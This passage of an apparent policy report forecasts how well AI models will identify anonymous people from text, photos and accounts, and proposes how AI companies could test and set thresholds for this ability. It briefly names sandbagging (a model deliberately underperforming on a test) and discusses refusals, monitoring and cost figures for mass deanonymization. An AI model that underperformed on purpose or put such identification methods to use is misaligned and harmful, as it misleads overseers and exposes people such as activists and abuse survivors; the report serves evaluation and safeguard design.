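| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 50% | 69% |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 45% | 54% |

The straight line and the lower logistic curve give the same forecast for the next model but diverge for later ones. A ceiling of 60% may be too low, since someone who posts little in one forum may have written thousands of comments elsewhere. The ceiling would also rise if people kept posting under the same usernames and companies kept training models on those posts.

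A sensible central estimate for the next equal step is 45%. An error of 14 points either way, as in the GPT-6 Astra example, gives a range of 31% to 59%. If the next model improves as little as Carbon did over Argon, it will score about 33%, just inside that range.

### What would bend the curve

The supply of new human writing could run short. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. If companies have already trained on most older public writing, further gains must come from new posts, archives they don't yet have, or better recall of what models have already stored.

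Companies could also leave personal writing out of the training data, though this would protect people only from new models. A model that had never seen Reddit would have little chance of producing a Reddit username from memory, even if it were better at everything else. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment on trivia supports this.

Better tools would raise accuracy when a model can't identify someone from memory. With web search, it can read a suspected author's published work and compare it with an unsigned text. Memory-only scores wouldn't show this improvement, so someone tracking only those scores could think progress had stopped when the danger was still growing.

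Falling prices raise the number of people identified even if accuracy stays the same. In the test on AI writing, GPT-6 Astra cost $74 per 1,000 documents. GPT-6.1 Sol, released less than four weeks later, cost $12.50 and scored only two points lower, so the same budget covers almost six times as many documents. Lermen and colleagues also saw lower cost as the main change in account linking.

The average score would fall if AI wrote more of the comments. Pangram labelled only 28 of the Reddit comments as AI-written. If AI wrote half of all Reddit comments, and models named the user for only 3.5% of those (Fable 5.2's accuracy on AI-written reviews), a future model that was right on 45% of the human comments would score 24% overall, which would look like a decline from today's 31%. A forecast therefore needs to specify that it covers human-written text.

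### When open-weight models catch up

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the date when one matches Fable 5.2 at identifying people is important in its own right.

In general ability, open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first closed model with the same score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, still Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier.

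The lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The eight-to-ten-month lag is probably the better guide here, because few developers would tune a model to name Reddit users, just as they can't tune one to a private test.

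Simply adding these lags to Fable 5.2's release date gives a wide range:

| Basis | Lag | Open model matches Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, at release | 64 to 175 days | January to May 2027 |
| Computer security | 6 to 7 months | May to June 2027 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | July to September 2027 |

Open models seem to be much further behind at naming people than any of these lags suggest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model Desai and colleagues tested on this task, scored 5.3% on the Reddit comments, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 31.1%. But DeepSeek's model was level with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so part of the gap reflects Anthropic's lead over other developers.

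DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also far from the strongest open model available. In the test on AI writing, it cost about $2.40 per 1,000 documents and scored 55.5%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $83 and scored 62.9%. GPT-5.5 passed Kimi's score in April 2026, more than six months before Kimi's weights became public. If there is a similar lag in naming people, an open model would match Fable 5.2 in late May 2027 at the earliest.

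The second half of 2027 is therefore the most likely time, with a substantial chance of 2028 or later. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same Reddit comments would greatly improve this estimate and cost about $100 at the price above. If it scored near 17%, it would be only about six weeks behind Opus 5.5. A score near 5% would suggest that open models lack the stored knowledge of individual writers, which might take much longer to fix.

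Open models may already have caught up at linking accounts with web search, since two of them were among the best in Wen and Li's October 2026 test.

### How recent forecasts did

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of how well models will identify people, and no forecasting site seems to have a question about it. Desai and colleagues expect the risk to grow and see no sign of a plateau, but they give no figures.

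Forecasts of overall AI progress have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with results from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

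Todd's own trend-based forecasts were also too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts can also predict progress too early. Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The same post found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, which gives no reason to expect it to vanish on a particular date.

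Todd's results are a reason to leave more room above a central estimate than below it, but they apply only partly to identifying people. This is because AI companies work hard to improve their models at mathematics and coding, whereas any improvement at naming Reddit users is probably a side effect.

### Forecasts for each ability

The ranges below are for the best publicly available systems at the end of 2027. They assume that companies keep training on public web text, that testers can get past refusals, and that the tests stay the same. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the result, although the ranges are based on judgement as much as calculation.

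| Test | Latest score | End of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr photographs placed within 1 km, no tools | 24%, Claude Mythos Preview | 30% to 45% |
| Age, education and income from text, average, one pass | 72%, GPT-5 | 73% to 80% |
| Human-written Reddit comments attributed, no tools | 32%, Fable 5.2, high effort | 40% to 70% |
| LinkedIn profiles linked to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision | 54%, GPT-5.2, high effort | 60% to 75% |
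| Interviewees identified from the full published set, web search | 3.4%, several models | 4% to 10% |

Geolocation has room to improve, since Mythos Preview's median error was about a fifth of Opus 5's. But if 35% of the photographs contain no usable evidence, as Astruc and colleagues estimated for another Flickr collection, no model can locate more than about 65% of them. Access to search could raise accuracy by a few percentage points in places with readable signs.

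Attribute inference should improve the least. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average score for age, education and income rose by only two points. If agents read more of each person's history, they will probably collect many more facts without becoming much more accurate on any one of them.

The range for authorship is the widest because authorship results depend most on training data. A model trained on more forum archives could exceed 70%, while one trained without Reddit could fall below today's 32%.

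For account linking, the forecast assumes Lermen and colleagues' pool of 89,000 accounts, because larger pools lower recall. Their method reached only 90% with ten candidates, which leaves limited room for improvement. On the open web, where search is the bottleneck, a better model may add only a few points unless it also has access to more data, such as a large social network's private index.

The interview forecast stays low because most interviewees revealed little that anyone could search for. Even so, a rise from 3.4% to 10% would increase the number identified from 43 to 125 of the 1,250.

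Face recognition needs a different kind of forecast. For specialised systems, the forecast depends mainly on who can search which galleries of face images. General models working from memory will probably learn to recognise more minor public figures, but their refusals hide too much of this ability for a numerical forecast to be reliable.

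## How AI companies could track the ability

The company that trains a model can test it before release, switch off its refusals and check whose writing was in the training data. Outside researchers usually can't do any of these. The company can also act on the results by adding safeguards, restricting a feature or delaying the release.

### What OpenAI tracks now

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI also studies five "research" categories, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging (deliberately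 underperforming on a test). Neither list includes identifying people, working out where a photograph was taken, or surveillance.

The likely reason is that OpenAI reserves the framework for risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because those risks didn't fit the criteria, and it now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It would probably leave out identification for the same reason.

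Under its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its test results for every tracked category when it releases a major model. It makes no such promise about other abilities, so it can leave identification out of a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) without violating the framework.

New laws have led OpenAI to cover a slightly different list of risks. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, but still not identification. Its definition of severe harm is much broader, and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Manipulation overlaps with the persuasion category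 that OpenAI had dropped, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A legal duty can therefore lead a company to add a risk to its framework without setting a measurable threshold for it.

OpenAI may change its list. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing categories, classing GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Hacking prompted the rewrite, so there is no particular reason to expect a new category for identification.

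A company can measure the ability without listing it in a framework. Anthropic's September 2026 study of military and intelligence uses tested how well its models could work out where photographs were taken and where Twitter users lived, and how well they could link simulated accounts. Publishing such a study doesn't in itself commit a company to repeating the tests on later models, or to acting if the scores pass a certain level.

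### Refusing and being unable

Whether a model will name someone depends partly on the product people use to access it. In autumn 2026, Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 1,258 Reddit comments in two ways, without web access. The model gave no answer for 323 comments (26%) through the coding program Claude Code, and for 14 (1%) through the programming interface, which lets software send requests straight to the model.

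These refusals could badly distort a score. Through the interface, at high reasoning effort, Fable 5.2 was right on 31% of the comments it answered, or roughly 387. Suppose it had the same ability in Claude Code, and a tester counted every refusal as a failure. If the model refused at random, it would score 23%. If it refused only when it would have been right, it would score 5%, and if it refused only when it would have been wrong, it would still score 31%. The tester can't tell from the refusal rate alone which of these is closest to the truth.

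Models sometimes refuse to identify a person because they can't. Desai and colleagues counted 162 responses in which Fable 5.2 declined in writing or called the author "anonymous". Only 50 of these mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person, and most of the "anonymous" answers cited a lack of evidence. Counting all 162 as privacy refusals would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

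OpenAI already works around this problem for its tracked categories by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better methods. A company could test identification in the same way and separately report how often each product refuses, as a measure of that product's safeguards.

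When a model does answer, it also has to limit how much it reveals. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this, GPTGeoChat. It contains 1,000 conversations in which annotators asked GPT-4V where a picture was taken, with each turn labeled by how precise a location it revealed. Models then had to judge when a conversation had revealed too much. For countries and cities, models trained for this task did about as well as general models that were only given instructions. For details such as the name of a restaurant or building, accurate moderation seemed to require the training.

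GPTGeoChat dates from when models mostly answered from the picture and the conversation. An agent can find an exact address while searching and then tell the user only the city. Wen and Li's agents often found a name and then withheld it, but someone who can read an agent's search log might still see the name. An updated GPTGeoChat should therefore label the agent's searches and notes as well as its replies.

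### Finding people to test on

A test needs people whose identities the tester already knows, and it shouldn't expose anyone who is hiding. Five sources meet these conditions, each with its own bias:

| Source | What it tests well | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers with pseudonymous accounts | Finding people who are trying to stay anonymous | Hard to recruit in large numbers |
| Private texts with known authors | Naming authors from memory | Authors are often specialists, such as reviewers |
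| One account split in two | Linking accounts on a large scale | The halves are more alike than two separate accounts |
| Public profiles with the identifying details removed | Linking accounts to real names | The owners weren't hiding |
| Texts and photographs newer than the model | Skill without memory of the item itself | Every new model needs a new set |

Companies should base decisions about safeguards mainly on results from the volunteers, since they are the only group in the table chosen because they had tried to stay anonymous. The other sources are cheaper and work well for frequent checks between the larger tests.

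How hard the test is depends largely on how thoroughly the tester removes identifying details from public profiles. If a company changes its removal rules from one model to the next, it could mistake an easier test for a better model.

Outsiders can be sure that a text is newer than a model's training data only if it appeared after the model's release. A company knows when it collected the training data, so it can test the model on newer text before release.

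The test also needs people who can't be found, to show how often the model names somebody anyway. When the model chooses from a fixed pool of candidates, the tester can remove the right person from the pool. The tester can't do this on the open web, but can write accounts for invented people and count any name the model gives for one of them as a false alarm. The tester must keep the names the model gives private, since they may belong to real people.

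A volunteer's answer key is dangerous because it links a secret account to a name. Desai and colleagues never sent reviewers' names or email addresses to the companies whose models they tested, and they scored the answers on their own computers. They also used services whose terms exclude such requests from training data. An AI company would have to be stricter, because it holds both the test and the training data. If the answer key got into the next training set, the model could learn the volunteers' identities from it.

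A company that runs the same test on many models should also hold back some of the accounts during development. Otherwise, if engineers keep adjusting an agent to the same volunteers, its scores will rise faster than its ability. Lermen and colleagues, for example, developed their Reddit method on one dataset and reported results from another.

### Running the tests

Companies should test how well each model can identify and locate the same set of people from memory alone, with public web search, and with any private data its product can access. Comparing the results shows which safeguard would help. If most of the ability comes from memory, the company could leave personal writing out of the next model's training data. If most of it comes from a social network's internal search, the company could restrict that search.

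The tests should cover low, default and maximum reasoning effort. Testing only at default settings can miss much of a model's ability, especially with people it knows only a little about. Human investigators should try some of the same accounts under matched time limits, so the company can tell whether the model adds anything to what people can already do.

A useful test has to be fairly large. If a system proposes 250 names and 90% are right, its measured precision has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A system with 10% recall would need 2,250 findable targets to propose that many names. At Lermen and colleagues' price of $1 to $4 per profile, one run would cost $2,250 to $9,000. Several runs with different tools and effort levels would still be cheap for a company that trains leading models, though recruiting the volunteers would cost more.

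During training, the company could use a simpler test as an early warning by asking each saved copy of the model to rate how familiar the volunteers' names and usernames are. These ratings predict fairly well whom a model can name. Copies from early in training may not answer such questions sensibly, so the company would first have to check that their ratings are meaningful.

The company can also count how many of each volunteer's posts are in the training data. Outsiders have only rough proxies for this number. Desai and colleagues tried several for the ICML reviewers, and the best was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open dataset. Its correlation with Fable 5.2's success at identifying the reviewer was only 0.31. The company could use the real counts to estimate how many posts make a person recognisable, and so predict the effect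 of adding a forum's archive before training on it.

Testing each new model isn't enough, because connecting an old model to a new source of data can improve its ability to identify people more than a new release would. OpenAI already applies its framework to significant new features and to the release of a model's weights, when either could take a model past a threshold. A company that tracked identification should do the same.

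### Setting a warning threshold

A threshold should take account of both how many people a system can find and how much each one costs:

cost per correct identification = cost per attempt / share of attempts that name the right person

A company that tracked only recall would overlook the risk from a very cheap system. Suppose a system identifies only 2% of its targets and costs 5 cents per attempt. Each correct identification then costs $2.50, and someone could run the system on all one million members of a forum for $50,000 and identify 20,000 of them.

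A company could reasonably start by requiring safeguards once a system either reaches 10% recall at 90% precision or brings the cost of a correct identification down to $10. At 10% recall, one in ten people with identifying information to find would be exposed to anyone who tried. At $10 each, an organisation with $100,000 could name 10,000 people. Both thresholds are value judgements, and a company more concerned about false accusations might require higher precision.

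The choice of whom to test matters more than the exact thresholds. Lermen and colleagues' result for the Hacker News users, 67% recall at no more than $6 per correct name, easily meets both thresholds, while Wen and Li's result for the full set of Anthropic interviews, 3.4% at an estimated $29 or more per person found, meets neither. A company could get the answer it preferred by choosing whom to test, so it should publish its selection rules before it sees any scores.

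A company should also start preparing before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI builds safety margins into its decisions and has treated some models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. For identification, a company can set the margin based on how fast the ability improves.

The calculation uses odds, as the forecast for Reddit comments did. A recall of 10% has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. A step as large as the one from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 multiplies the odds by 2.24. If one step that large could happen before the next full test, the company should act when the odds reach 0.111 / 2.24 = 0.050, a recall of 4.7%.

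Users may also get more out of a model than the tester did. Raising Opus 5.5 from medium to maximum effort multiplied its odds by 1.76 on accounts it knew at least a little. A tester who ran only medium effort would need a larger margin:

| What could change before the next full test | Odds multiplied by | Recall at which to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 10% |
| One better model | 2.24 | 4.7% |
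| One better model, and more reasoning effort | 3.94 | 2.7% |
| Two better models | 5.02 | 2.2% |

By this calculation, the 3.4% from the interviews is already high enough to justify work on safeguards if testing stops at medium effort. This conclusion is shaky because the growth rates come from tests where models name authors from memory, and nobody has measured how fast web-based identification improves. It may improve more slowly where search is the limiting step. A company could measure its own rates by testing several successive models.

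A wide margin also requires a large test. With 338 targets, a recall of 2.7% means finding nine people, and the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%. With 2,250 targets, the same recall means finding about 61 people, which narrows the range to between 2% and 3.5%.

### Is it a dangerous capability?

AI companies use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, to decide on safeguards and releases. One reason to include identification in these tests is the harm it could do to people. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*, a February 2026 report on AI geolocation, lists covert and authoritarian surveillance, discriminatory policing, threats to women, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). It also warns that people may become afraid to speak or assemble freely. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the project behind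 the report, so at least one government safety body considers the risk worth studying. Both Desai et al. and Lermen et al. name activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse among those most at risk. A single correct answer can be enough to put such a person in danger, even if the model's average recall is low.

The main argument against tracking this ability is that safety frameworks exist for catastrophes. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Identification meets most of these criteria. A risk counts as new if the same result wasn't possible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and the classical method found almost nobody in the LinkedIn test. Identification is also impossible to undo, because nobody can make a secret police force forget a name it has learned.

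Whether the harm is severe enough is much harder to settle. To use invented numbers, suppose a government spends $1 million to $4 million running an agent on a million of its critics' accounts, and finds 3.4% of them, or 34,000 people. If it killed or tortured one in ten, the 3,400 victims would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But a government can often already force a local platform to hand over the names, so AI would add most where the critics use foreign platforms.

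Much of the harm would also be spread across many small cases, caused by thousands of stalkers, employers and former partners. No single case would come near the 50 deaths in OpenAI's newer definition, even if the total harm were greater. Whether people want frameworks to cover identification will therefore depend on whether they think frameworks should prevent single disasters or reduce total harm.

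Identification can also contribute to cyberattacks, a danger that OpenAI already tracks. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could pick out important employees and gain their trust online. They cite research in which AI agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets and wrote phishing emails that people clicked on about as often as those written by human experts. An attacker who knows which pseudonymous account belongs to a network administrator has a better chance of breaking into the network.

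OpenAI's research categories look like the best fit. They cover abilities that don't meet all the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing measurements for these abilities and sharing summaries where feasible. It would then test identification regularly without applying the strictest safeguards, which it reserves for the gravest risks, such as biological weapons.

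Another objection is that testing is pointless if companies can't block the behaviour. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking because their method uses summarising, searching and ranking, all of which people also do for innocent reasons. When they had a model summarise the histories of about 15,000 Reddit users, it refused for only 83 of them, and it did so because the histories contained inappropriate content.

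This objection is strong for linking accounts but weaker for naming an author from memory, where the task is a single plain request. The difference between Claude Code and the programming interface suggests that a company can change how often a model refuses such requests. Monitoring could also catch some account linking, because summarising thousands of strangers and then searching for each of them is unusual. A stalker with one target would be hard to notice. According to Constantin, OpenAI has already accepted monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. Scores would be useful even if companies could block nothing, because forums could limit bulk downloads and researchers could check a dataset before releasing it.

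Companies may also argue that their own safeguards achieve little while rivals offer the same ability. OpenAI's framework allows it, subject to conditions, to relax safeguards in a tracked category when another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. The argument is somewhat persuasive for web search, where open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's test. It is less so for identifying who wrote a text, since the only open model that Desai and colleagues tested named 5% of the Reddit users, compared with 31% for Fable 5.2.

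Publishing a test might teach people how to identify others, and researchers disagree about how much to release. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data because releasing them would make attacks trivially easy. Desai and colleagues published their prompt after informing Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that anyone could already paste a text into a chatbot and that delay would only keep writers from learning of the risk.

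A company could publish its scores, costs and selection rules while keeping the agent and the volunteers' accounts private. Readers would then have to trust the company's figures, and the company has an interest in reporting low scores. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by holding the volunteers' accounts and the answer key and running the same test on every company's models.
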